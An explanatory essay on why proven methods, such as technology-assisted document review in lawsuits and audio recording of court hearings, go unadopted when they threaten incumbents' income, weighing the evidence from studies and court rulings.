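# Why proven safety and verification methods go unadopted when they threaten incumbents' revenue

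## What the revenue explanation claims and how a case can test it

A method that makes expert work safer, cheaper or easier to check can have good evidence behind it and still go unused. One explanation, the revenue explanation, is that the people who decide whether to use the method would lose income if they did. This explanation comes up in discussions of software that sorts documents for lawyers who bill for reading them, a machine that sedates patients for whom an anaesthetist would otherwise charge, and outside audits that could delay the release of an AI model.

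The revenue explanation is hard to establish because a method can work and cost somebody money, yet be delayed for some other reason. Delay alone proves very little, since slow adoption is normal even among firms that would keep the gains themselves. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, cite a classic finding by the economist Edwin Mansfield that more than ten years passed before half of the major American iron and steel firms adopted by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines, which all of them eventually used.

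According to the revenue explanation, a validated method stays out of routine use because the people who decide whether to use it would lose income by doing so, and they would have used it, or used it much sooner, if it had not threatened their income.

### Terms and measures

A method is validated if someone has measured its performance against a stated comparator and others can inspect the results. The comparator matters because software that beats a tired junior lawyer may do worse than a careful senior one. Adoption means routine use in the cases the method suits, not just approval, purchase or trial use.

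An incumbent is a person, firm or profession that already earns money from the work a method would change. The revenue threat is the income the incumbent would lose if the method became routine. Permission is a ruling or approval that lets people use a method without requiring them to. A mandate requires them to use it or explain why they do not.

Many of the methods at issue pick out certain items from a larger set, such as relevant documents, suspicious scans or machine-written text. Suppose a set of 10,000 documents contains 100 relevant ones, and a program picks out 160, of which 80 are relevant. Its recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of the relevant documents that it found, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Its precision is the share of its picks that were relevant, which is 80 of 160, or 50%. Its false positive rate is the share of the irrelevant documents that it picked,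 which is 80 of 9,900, or about 0.8%. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1% for a program whose picks are wrong half the time.

Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The program sorts 9,900 of the 10,000 documents correctly, for a score of 99%, but a program that rejects every document without reading any would also score 99%. In real searches the imbalance is usually greater, with over 99.9% of documents irrelevant, according to the Stanford NLP Group's textbook on information retrieval.

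### Why an incumbent may decline a better method

The simplest reason is fee-for-service payment. When customers pay for each hour, procedure or item of work, less work means less income for the provider. In a hypothetical lawsuit, a client must search a million documents, and its law firm charges $60 an hour for reviewers who each read 50 documents an hour. That speed is realistic. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, describes reviewers reading more than 50 documents an hour and gives about 100 as the highest speed claimed. Software costing $100,000 would leave only 5% of the documents for people to read.

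| | Hours of reading | Law firm bills | Software costs | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 20,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Software, then people read 5% | 1,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Change | −19,000 | −$1,140,000 | +$100,000 | −$1,040,000 |

The client saves $1.04 million, the firm loses $1.14 million in billings, and the software's seller receives the $100,000 difference. If the client relies on the firm to evaluate the software, it is relying on the party that would lose the most money from its adoption.

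The firm loses less in profit than in billings, though. If it pays its reviewers $40 an hour, it keeps $20 of each $60 it bills, so 19,000 fewer hours cost it $380,000 in profit. The client could pay a flat $500,000 for a search done with software, on top of the $160,000, and both sides would be better off. The threat therefore comes from hourly billing as much as from the software, and anyone arguing for the revenue explanation has to explain why nobody changed how the firm was paid.

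Sometimes a new method would benefit a firm's owner but hurt an employee whose reports the owner relies on. This happened in an experiment with football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Atkin and his co-authors invented a die, a metal cutting tool, that cuts more of a football's pentagonal panels from each sheet of artificial leather, and in May 2012 they gave it to 35 randomly chosen manufacturers. It cut total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. More than 90% of firms paid their cutters purely by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first. Some cutters misled the owners about its value.

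The economists then changed the pay without changing the die. At each of 15 firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a one-time bonus of roughly a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could work with the die. Another 16 firms got a reminder and the offer of a fresh demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those 13 firms in the bonus group had adopted it, compared with none in the other group.

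These are small numbers, and owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of the incentive problem, so money was not the only difference between the groups. The economists argue that extra attention to the die cannot by itself account for the result. Still, researchers seldom get to vary income while holding the method fixed, and here adoption rose when workers no longer lost income. The two bonuses totaled $270 per firm, against a typical saving of about $413 a month. Atkin and colleagues could not tell whether owners had not paid such bonuses themselves because the idea had not occurred to them or because changing the pay scheme seemed more trouble than it was worth.

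A firm that owns the whole business and keeps every saving can also be slow to improve. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), compares what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outsider who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is *P* before the invention and *P′* after, the monopolist gains only *P′ − P*. If the cut in costs is large, the outsider can collect royalties equal to all of *P′*. For example, if such an invention costs $3 million to make and would raise a monopolist's yearly profit from $10 million to $12 million, then counting one year's profit, the outsider would clear $9 million and the monopolist would lose $1 million. If the cut is small, the royalty per unit cannot exceed the saving per unit, since firms can go back to the old technique,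 but Arrow proved that the outsider's reward is still larger than the monopolist's gain.

Economists call this the replacement effect because a monopolist that innovates merely replaces itself. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, traces the name to Jean Tirole. Arrow also showed that the outsider's advantage, as a ratio, shrinks as the invention's cut in costs grows. Existing profit therefore weakens a monopolist's incentive to innovate most, in proportion, when the improvement is modest.

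Arrow was writing about invention rather than adoption, and his monopolist always gains from a better method, though less than an outsider would. The law firm in the invented lawsuit instead loses money, because the saving goes to its client. Arrow's argument also assumes that nobody else can enter the market. If a rival firm can offer the client the $160,000 search, the first firm will lose the $1.2 million even if it refuses the software. For Shapiro, the central issue is whether profitable sales would move to whichever firm offers customers more. Where customers find it hard to switch, an incumbent can delay with less risk of losing sales.

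Incumbents can also act together, through legislatures, licensing boards and professional rules. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why some groups manage this and others do not, and later restated the argument in the entry "collective action" in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. If ten identical firms share an interest, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, which may be enough to justify the effort. In a group of a million, each member gets only a millionth, so everyone waits for someone else to act. Suppose a method would cost 200 specialists $100,000 a year each and save ten million patients $3 each. The patients would gain $30 million in total and the specialists would lose $20 million, but only the specialists would each have enough at stake to attend a hearing on the method.

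Olson gave a separate account of large groups, such as doctors and lawyers. These groups organise when they have what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member does his or her share. Professional associations have many: certification, referrals, insurance, journals, and in some places a rule that only members may practise. Olson thought such organisations tend to decide slowly and so hold back technical progress.

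The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes the general claim about size. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, and very large constituencies such as women and Black Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than small ones have. The number of people on each side therefore doesn't show who blocked a method. Who pays also matters. If one insurer covers all ten million patients, it receives the whole $30 million saving and has more at stake than all the specialists together.

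There is some evidence that organised incumbents slow the spread of new technologies. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) studied the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. It compared technologies that had a close predecessor, whose producers had something to defend, with technologies that had none. Political institutions that affect how hard it is to put up barriers, such as democracy and effective courts, made significantly more difference to the spread of the technologies with a predecessor. This evidence is indirect because the study did not measure lobbying itself, but it is hard to think of another reason why courts should matter more for those technologies.

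In the model in Comin and Hobijn's 2006 draft, blocking a new technology is worthwhile only if legislators can easily put up barriers, the old producers earn enough to reward them for it, and the new technology is only modestly better. If it is far better, buyers switch despite the barriers. Lobbying is therefore a less likely explanation than it first appears when a method is far better than the old one but has long gone unused.

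### Rival explanations

A method may have gone unadopted because the proof was weak or covered only a narrow range of cases. Many medical practices that looked good have failed when tested. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 randomised trials. Of these, 1,644 tested practices already in use, and in 396 the practice proved no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. National guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more harm. A hospital that had been slow to adopt them would have been right. These failures are a reason to wait for a good trial, but they don't justify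 ignoring one, since researchers may well pick doubtful practices to test and most of these practices had spread before there was good evidence for them.

Fear of liability could also explain why a proven method goes unadopted. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a professional met the standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a competent member of the profession. If something goes wrong, a professional who tried a new method can't point to colleagues who do the same, as one who followed custom can. Once most of the profession uses the method, the same fear can encourage adoption, because professionals then have to defend leaving it out.

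When incumbents fear losing revenue, official approval is often missing too. Pace and Zakaras asked why litigants were not using software to sort documents. Among the barriers, they listed the outside lawyers' loss of a "historical revenue stream", doubts about performance, and the risk to clients. They called the lack of any court ruling for or against the software "perhaps most important".

New methods also disrupt routines. They may require retraining, new equipment or changes by people at later stages of the work, and the adopter bears these burdens immediately, before seeing the benefits.

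Professionals may also resist a method because they trust their own judgement. An experienced practitioner remembers the case that the program got wrong and may never have seen a count of their own mistakes. This resistance can look exactly like the defence of a fee, but it should be just as strong in people on a fixed salary.

None of these explanations excludes the others. A lawyer who would lose $1.14 million in billings may also sincerely doubt the software, and may doubt it more readily because of the money. The threat to revenue can also create one of the other obstacles, as when a profession lobbies against approval of a method and then cites the lack of approval as its reason for not adopting it.

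### Four questions for each case

1. How good was the proof, and against what comparator? A method that beats no treatment, or beats a weak version of current practice, gives an incumbent an honest reason to hesitate. The date matters as well, because the delay that needs explaining begins when the good evidence appeared and not when somebody invented the method.

2. Who lost income, and could they block the method? Both halves are necessary. People who would lose heavily but have no say cannot be the cause of the delay, and neither can people who have the say but would lose nothing.

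3. What else explains the delay? The most useful evidence comes from people with the same training and the same studies in front of them but different pay. If salaried practitioners take up a method that their fee-earning colleagues refuse, income is a good suspect. If both refuse it, or if a method that threatens nobody's income spreads just as slowly, something else is probably at work.

4. What happened when a court, regulator, payer, insurer or standards body applied pressure? The kind of pressure matters. If permission arrives and use stays low, lack of approval was not the main obstacle. A mandate may raise use whatever the original obstacle was, so its success says little about the cause. The most telling change is one in payment alone, with the evidence, the law and the method all as they were before.

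## Computer-assisted document review in lawsuits

Before a civil trial, American and English courts require each side to give the other side any documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. Each side searches its own files, hands over the responsive documents (those covered by the other side's request) and withholds any that are privileged, such as advice from its lawyers. The side doing the search usually pays for it and chooses the method. When there are millions of emails, lawyers often search for keywords and read only the emails that match.

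Technology-assisted review (TAR), which lawyers also call predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents and ranks or sorts the rest. It threatens the income law firms earn by charging to read documents, as in the invented lawsuit above.

### How the software works

One example is *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations firm, MSL. MSL had about three million emails to search, and the federal magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, described its plan in his opinion. Senior lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or irrelevant. They added documents they had chosen themselves, the top fifty hits from various keyword searches, and about 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. The software learned from these examples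 to recognize relevant emails and gave every email a score from 0 to 100.

The lawyers would then train the software in rounds. In each round they would read at least 500 more emails from different parts of the collection, and the software would adjust its scores to match their decisions. MSL planned seven rounds, and Peck reserved the right to order more. After the last round, the lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected, to check whether it had missed anything important. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers coded during the process, including the irrelevant ones.

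Someone also has to decide how far down the ranking to go. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the top 40,000 emails, which would cost $200,000 at $5 each. Peck refused to set a cutoff in advance because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked below the top 40,000.

The sample size of 2,399 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points either way, with 95% confidence. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401 emails, and a small correction for a collection of three million lowers this to 2,399. The two-point margin applies to the share of all emails that are relevant, not to recall, which is estimated from only the relevant emails in the sample. If 1% of the emails are relevant, the sample will contain about 24 of them, and an estimate of 75% recall from 24 emails could be off by about 17 points either way. Lawyers and software sellers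 often confuse the two margins, according to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021).

Losses compound when lawyers use several methods in a row. If keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents, technology-assisted review (TAR) finds 80% of those, and human readers recognise 75% of the relevant documents TAR found, the whole process finds 42% of the relevant documents. A firm that reports only TAR's 80% leaves out most of the loss.

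A newer version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software shows reviewers the documents most likely to be relevant first, learns from each decision, and reorders the rest. The reviewers stop when relevant documents become too rare to justify more reading.

### The 2009 comparison

The best-known evidence for TAR is in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). Maura Grossman was then a lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and Gordon Cormack is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. The paper uses data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs so that researchers can test search methods on the same material.

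The organisers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. For each request, human reviewers judged which documents in a sample of about 7,000 were relevant. The teams could appeal against any of these decisions, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. The final decisions became the answer key. Grossman and Cormack used that key to score the software-assisted teams and the human reviewers' original decisions. They estimated from the sample how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

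They compared five searches, four by Cormack's own Waterloo team and one, on the destruction of documents, by a company called H5.

| Subject of request | Manual reviewers | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Mostly law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Mostly law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
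| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

On average, people on the TAR teams read only 1.9% of the collection. The Waterloo team spent a total of about 118 hours on its four requests. Reading the whole collection once, at 50 documents an hour, would take more than 16,700 hours.

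The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the 17-point difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Almost all of the recall difference came from the requests about forecasts and document destruction. On the other three, the two methods found about the same share of the relevant documents. The safest interpretation is that TAR found at least as many relevant documents as manual review did, with far fewer false hits and a small fraction of the reading.

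The two very low recall scores belong to lawyers working for professional document-review companies. The law students among the manual reviewers, whose inclusion critics often object to, had respectable recall. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the professionals had missed on two requests, and judged that 65% were plain errors and only 4% were open to argument. In one of the missed emails, which a reviewer had marked as irrelevant to a request about the destruction of documents, someone says he will be "shredding" until 11 am. Grossman and Cormack classified the misses themselves, so a sceptic may discount the percentages somewhat.

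A more serious limit is that they chose two of the eleven teams, knowing that these had done best on their requests. They corrected their significance tests for this, and the precision result remained significant by a wide margin. But the correction only guards against mistaking luck for skill and doesn't make the two teams typical.

### The case for human readers

The fullest reply is *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020). Robert Keeling was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, Rishi Chhatwal was an in-house lawyer at AT&T, and their two co-authors worked for a consulting firm. The four averaged recall across all 24 searches that the eleven TREC teams submitted and got 41.4%, well below the 59.3% for manual review.

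This comparison isn't quite fair either, because seven of the 24 searches were for two requests for which Grossman and Cormack have no manual figure, and the organisers thought the answer key for one of those requests was unreliable. Without those seven searches, the average rises to about 49%, still ten points below the human reviewers. A law firm that bought TAR in 2011 without knowing which product was good could reasonably have feared worse results than it got from human reviewers.

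Keeling and colleagues also argue that the appeals favoured the software teams. The teams won 89.7% of their appeals on average, the human reviewers had no chance to answer, and the lawyers who ruled knew which side was appealing. But many plain mistakes by the reviewers would also explain the high success rate, so this objection is hard to weigh. Their objection about precision is stronger. At Waterloo a person had read every document that the team handed over, so nobody can tell how much of the 84.7% precision was due to the software. Grossman and Cormack compared people reading a small selection made with software to people reading everything.

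As Keeling and colleagues also point out, however, hardly anyone reads every document. The usual alternative to TAR is to run a keyword search and read the results, and they knew of no study that compared the two. The limited evidence on keyword searches is unfavorable. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked skilled paralegals to search until they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents in a legal matter. The paralegals believed they had reached that target, but they had found only 20%.

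Few studies have directly repeated the comparison with human review. In a 2010 study, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two human teams and two software companies repeat part of a review for a telecoms merger. All four had a recall of around 50%, measured against the original lawyers' choices, and the software had somewhat better precision. Later research has mostly compared one kind of TAR with another. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), for example, covers tests on documents from four real legal matters, but it uses human decisions to train and score the software and does not compare the software with a human team.

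In their own experiment, Keeling and colleagues took a real matter with more than 10 million documents, used TAR to select a set that would contain 75% of the relevant ones, and had lawyers read the selection. They report that the lawyers' reading raised precision from 80.7% to 96.4%, but 96.4% looks too high. In a test sample of 1,602 documents, the reviewers kept 1,384 and rejected 218, and experts judged 57 of the rejections wrong. The 96.4% seems to be the share of the sample that the reviewers did not wrongly reject, which is not precision, and the published table has no expert verdict on the documents they kept. If 80.7% of the sample was relevant, precision after the lawyers' reading would be about 89%. That is still a gain, and it may be worth paying for if a client is worried about handing over irrelevant secrets.

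Keeling and colleagues say they use TAR in almost all of their matters. They are arguing about whether people should still read the documents the software selects, which greatly affects fees. They state that reviewers removed more than 700,000 irrelevant documents, or 15.75% of those they read, which implies that people read over four million documents the software had selected. At the rates in the invented lawsuit, that reading would bring in about $5 million. A firm can therefore adopt TAR and still keep much of the income it was supposed to threaten.

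That doesn't show that the money shaped their view. Chhatwal reached the same conclusion as the others, although his employer pays for document review and would save money by doing less of it. Grossman also has an interest, since by 2021 she ran a law and consulting firm specialising in electronic discovery.

### Who earned the money

RAND obtained usable cost figures for 57 lawsuits and investigations from eight companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing documents, processing the files for 19%, and collecting them for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the total, and they were the main recipients of review spending in 45 of the 49 cases with complete review figures. The companies were all very large and had volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary litigants.

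None of the eight companies RAND studied used technology-assisted review (TAR) to review documents, and at the end of 2011 the researchers found no published case in which anyone had. RAND thought the lack of a court ruling was perhaps a bigger barrier than lost revenue. It expected that routine use could follow if a few bold companies used the software openly and won judges' approval.

One difficulty for the revenue explanation is that the companies paid the bills and could have told their lawyers what to do. RAND found that their legal departments were already moving the first reading of documents from their usual law firms to cheaper specialists. The clients were thus willing to cut their lawyers' income when they saw a safe way to do it. They had not yet done so with TAR, which suggests that they had doubts of their own.

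Much of the income at risk belonged to the temporary lawyers whom law firms and review companies hire by the project to do first readings. These lawyers had the most to lose from computer-assisted review and no say in whether it was adopted. Keeling and colleagues quote a job site for them, which acknowledged that demand for large numbers of temporary lawyers had dwindled as the technology improved.

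### Permission without obligation

A court ruling soon tested RAND's judgement. In October 2011 Peck had written in a trade magazine that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court to approve TAR, and in February 2012 he approved it himself in *Da Silva Moore*. He did not order anyone to use it, as the two sides had already agreed that MSL could use it and were arguing about how. He wrote that lawyers no longer had to fear being the first to use it, and encouraged them to consider it in cases with large volumes of data.

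Other courts followed, including the United States Tax Court, which rejected the government's argument that the technology was unproven. In 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* that it was "now black letter law" that a party wishing to use TAR on its own documents may do so. After that, American lawyers could hardly cite a lack of judicial approval as a reason to avoid it.

Permission to use TAR did not remove every legal risk. Judges disagreed about whether a party that used TAR had to show its opponent the documents it had trained the software on, including irrelevant ones. A party that searched by keyword seldom faced such demands. Peck warned in *Rio Tinto* against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because arguing about TAR could cost more than using it saved. Six years later Grossman and Cormack were still complaining that lawyers expected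 proof that TAR worked but accepted keyword searches and manual review without any test.

An English case shows that the risk was real and gives lawyers who hear of it a reason for caution unrelated to fees. Mondaq's *Judge criticises unilateral decisions taken by a party during the disclosure process* reports that the claimants used computer-assisted review on 220,000 documents without consulting the other side, and concluded that only 0.38% were relevant. The judge criticised the exercise and ordered a fresh manual review.

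American judges have allowed TAR but mostly refused to require it. In two cases before 2014, they declined to make a company switch to TAR, but each company had already spent over $1 million on its search. In a 2012 case, a Delaware judge told both sides to use TAR or explain why not. They agreed that only the defendant would use it, since the plaintiff had too few documents to save much.

In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination over her demotion, asked the court to make it search its files with technology-assisted review (TAR). The city preferred keywords, though it had spent little or nothing on the search so far. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keywords, and said he would have liked the city to use it. But he refused to order it, citing a principle of the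 Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party answering a request is best placed to choose its own methods. He wrote that TAR might one day be so common that refusing it would be unreasonable, but that it had not reached that point.

The city said it refused because of the cost and because the two sides had quarrelled so much over the scope of the search that it doubted they could agree on the training documents. Salaried lawyers and staff in its own legal department would do the reading, so it had no outside fees to protect. Such cases can help separate income from other motives, and here people on salaries also turned the method down. Their salaries also made the software's price harder to recover, because the city would have paid the same wages either way, while a company that pays reviewers by the hour saves money when they spend less time reading.

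*Hyles* is a single case, and it also suggests a motive that has little to do with lawyers' fees or software prices. The party searching its documents is looking for evidence that its opponent wants, so higher recall mostly helps the opponent. In *Hyles*, the opponent asked for TAR. A company may be content with a method that is legally reasonable but misses many relevant documents.

### An English duty to explain, and American regulators

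England's Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial cases, do more than permit TAR. The two sides fill in a form about how they will search for documents, the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*. Parties that have decided against TAR should use it to explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review, though smaller cases are not exempt. According to a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, parties need not justify using technology to review documents. The governing rules, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, came into force in October 2022.

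This rule is a mild mandate in the sense defined earlier, because a party with a decent reason can still refuse. It also addresses the problem in *Hyles*, where the city could simply refuse. *How technology assisted review is helping parties to work smarter*, by the law firm B P Collins, describes TAR as increasingly standard in large or complex English cases but gives no figures. Without a count from before and after 2022, nobody can say how much the rule contributed to TAR's use.

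American antitrust authorities can apply another kind of pressure, because a company seeking approval for a merger has to satisfy them about its documents. The evidence here is second-hand. Keeling and colleagues quote Tracy Greer, who wrote in a 2017 paper from the perspective of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division that TAR gives "better and more consistent" results than manual review. They disagree, and warn that a company using TAR in a regulator's investigation may lose the chance to have its lawyers read the selected documents before handing them over. If so, the company has to weigh cheaper review against the risk of disclosing secrets, and its law firm stands to lose the work of checking the selected documents as well as the initial manual review.

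### Use in 2026, and generative AI

The trade blog eDiscovery Today (2026) surveyed 559 people in the business, more than four-fifths of them American. Of these, 34.4% said they used predictive coding in all or most of their cases, and 26.9% in very few or none. The respondents were volunteers, and 37.4% worked for software or service providers, who have more reason than most to use it and to say so, so use among ordinary litigators is probably lower. But the published figures are not broken down by case size, and someone who handles only small cases may be right not to use TAR.

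In fourteen years, TAR went from no known use in a published case to regular use by perhaps a third of specialists. Court approval probably helped, since lawyers had said they were waiting for it and use grew after it came. But the lack of approval cannot have been the only obstacle, or TAR would have become routine in large cases soon after 2015. Lost income is another plausible obstacle, as are disputes over training documents, the cost in smaller cases and the searching side's weak interest in finding more documents. The available figures are not enough to tell how much each of these mattered.

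Generative AI has since removed the need for people to label thousands of example documents first. A lawyer writes instructions describing what is relevant, and a language model labels each document. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A generative tool from the software company Relativity had 87.7% recall, compared with 64.4% for a managed review that used the same company's older TAR software. The generative tool's precision was lower, at 28.6% compared with 39.2%.

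Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and concluded that the two recall figures measure different things. In the older process, junior lawyers read the documents the software picked and made the final decision, while the generative tool's picks were accepted without human review. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert in charge of the scoring considered relevant, so no process that left the final decision to them could have had a recall much above 66%. With the same human check added, the generative tool's recall fell to 59.5%.

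Without the check, the older software's recall was 97.2%, but only because it listed about three-quarters of the collection. A fairer comparison was with a program that Cormack and Grossman had developed themselves. They trained it on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, and it did about as well as the generative tool. The expert had read only 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones, so all these percentages are rough. They also come from a single case.

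The result counts against the claim that human readers improve a review. They removed irrelevant documents, but they also threw out about a third of the relevant ones. If clients accept this, it will be harder to bill for the second reading, which TAR had left largely in place.

The change is at an early stage. In the eDiscovery Today survey, 17.7% of respondents used generative AI in all or most of their cases. Asked about the biggest business trend of 2026, 33.8% chose growing pressure on prices, including a push to make AI review a cheap standard product. Clients cannot yet easily tell how much of the saving they will get. Relativity sells its generative tool by subscription, which includes an allowance of AI "units", and charges extra for use beyond it. The company declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how large the allowance and the charges were.

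## Audio recording in California courtrooms

California's courts have wanted for decades to use audio recorders for some of the work of court reporters, who take down every word spoken at a hearing. But state law, in Government Code section 69957, bans electronic recording in most cases. Reporters cannot choose how a court keeps its record, but their associations have opposed attempts to loosen the restrictions. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court made an exception for people who cannot afford to hire a reporter.

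### What the record is for and who earns money from it

An appeal court presumes that the trial judge was right and does not hear the witnesses again, so the person appealing has to show a mistake from the record of what people said. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026) explained in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* that without a word-for-word record, many appeals fail before any judge considers their merits. The two sides can agree on a written summary instead, or ask the trial judge to settle one, but the process is cumbersome and she did not think it could replace a word-for-word record across the whole system. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a charity that helps with appeals, said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because nobody had made a record of their hearings.

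Most court reporters write shorthand on a stenotype, a small keyboard on which they press several keys at once, and type up their notes when someone orders a transcript. The court pays them a salary for attending hearings, and whoever orders a transcript usually pays them by the page. *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983) reports that the average salary in American federal courts was $32,427 and that the average reporter took in another $26,980 from official transcripts, before expenses. Page fees therefore made up about 45% of the total. Congress's auditors reported in *Federal Judiciary's Court Reporting System* (GAO, 1981) that many federal reporters overcharged for transcripts and ran private businesses from court offices.

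A recording system separates capturing what is said from transcribing it. Several microphones feed separate tracks, so a listener can later isolate one speaker. A court employee monitors the sound through headphones and keeps a log of who is speaking. If someone wants a transcript, a typist makes it from the recording and the log. The court no longer needs a stenographer in the room, and the per-page transcript fees can go to a typing company instead.

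### The 1983 federal trial

Congress's auditors claimed that audio recording would save millions of dollars. Court reporters objected, and Congress ordered a trial. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, put tape recorders in twelve courtrooms for about six months while the official reporters worked as usual. Whenever someone ordered a transcript from the reporter, the Center ordered a second one from a company that had only the tape and the log. All 29 official reporters also made their own backup tapes. The trial therefore compared typists who had a tape with stenographers who had both their notes and a tape.

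Proofreaders marked every difference between the two transcripts, and the researchers then listened to the tape to see which was right. In 680 pages, they checked every difference this way. For a larger sample of 2,483 pages, panels of judges and lawyers first picked out the differences likely to matter to someone using the transcript, for example in deciding an appeal. The panels chose 744 of the 6,781 differences they reviewed.

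| | Typed from tape | Official reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per page | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Share of all differences in which this version was right | 58% | 42% |
| Share of important differences in which this version was right | 62% | 38% |
| Ordinary transcripts filed with the court within 30 days | 83% | 64% |
| Projected cost to the court per year | $18,604 | $40,514 |

A typist who was right in 58% of the disagreements got far more than 58% of the words right, because the two versions agreed on most words. The errors per page are the study's error counts divided by its 680 pages, excluding stutters and false starts, which the typists were free to omit. Reporters did better at spelling: they were right in 142 of 337 spelling differences and the typists in 35, with most of the rest unresolved. The filing figures may be biased in the typists' favor, because reporters sometimes gave the parties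 their transcripts before filing the court's copy.

Judging accuracy against the tape could also have favoured the typists, who had worked from it. Greenwood and his co-authors reduced this risk by counting every unclear passage in the stenographer's favour, and the typists still did better overall. They did better in eight of the eleven courts that supplied transcripts for the comparison, the stenographers did better in one, and the other two were about even.

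Counts of errors on the typed page also exclude anything the machine failed to record. Operators in eight of the twelve courtrooms reported breakdowns that left gaps. One court missed five sessions on five different days, and another missed half a day because of a faulty microphone. In one courtroom, twenty minutes of testimony went unrecorded because the operator was not listening through his headphones. The cost estimate included a spare recorder, but the courtrooms in the study had none.

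The reporters' national associations and Stenograph, an equipment maker, soon commissioned separate critiques. Both criticized the choice of courts and the estimated savings, and the associations' consultants suggested that the sampling could have missed gaps in the taped transcripts. The Center's replies appear in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Court Reporters and Electronic Recording* (1984). The Center admitted leaving out training costs and changes in the value of money, which it thought made little difference. It had given the consultants more than 800 cassettes and 10,000 pages of documents, and by its account they published no recount of the errors and declined the remaining transcripts. The critics were right that twelve courtrooms chosen partly for their judges' interest could not represent every federal court. But Congress wanted to know whether recording could work, and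 the trial showed that it could when courts trained their operators and chose competent typists.

In September 1983 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, allowed each trial judge to choose audio recording or keep a stenographer. The Conference approved digital recorders in 1999 after further pilots, according to *Digital Recording Officially Approved*, a newsletter from the vendor Liberty Recording.

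### Evidence from the states

Earlier state studies comparing stenographers with audio recording had produced conflicting results. In Los Angeles in 1972, stenographers were more accurate in all but two of the test proceedings. In Sacramento a year later, they made most of the errors in 35 of 37 transcripts, although their national association objected that the researchers had changed the rules midway and penalised stenographers for tidying up speech. Studies in New York and Utah favoured stenographers, but the Utah study treated the stenographer's transcript as correct and so could not detect the stenographer's errors. The New York study seems to have used the same method.

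Alaska's courts had kept their official record on audiotape for 23 years by the time of the federal trial. The reporters' national association sponsored a study suggesting that the state could cut its costs by 10% to 25% by switching to stenographers, if the stenographers also did the courtroom clerk's work. The state's legislative auditors concluded that Alaska was saving as much as $800,000 a year by recording.

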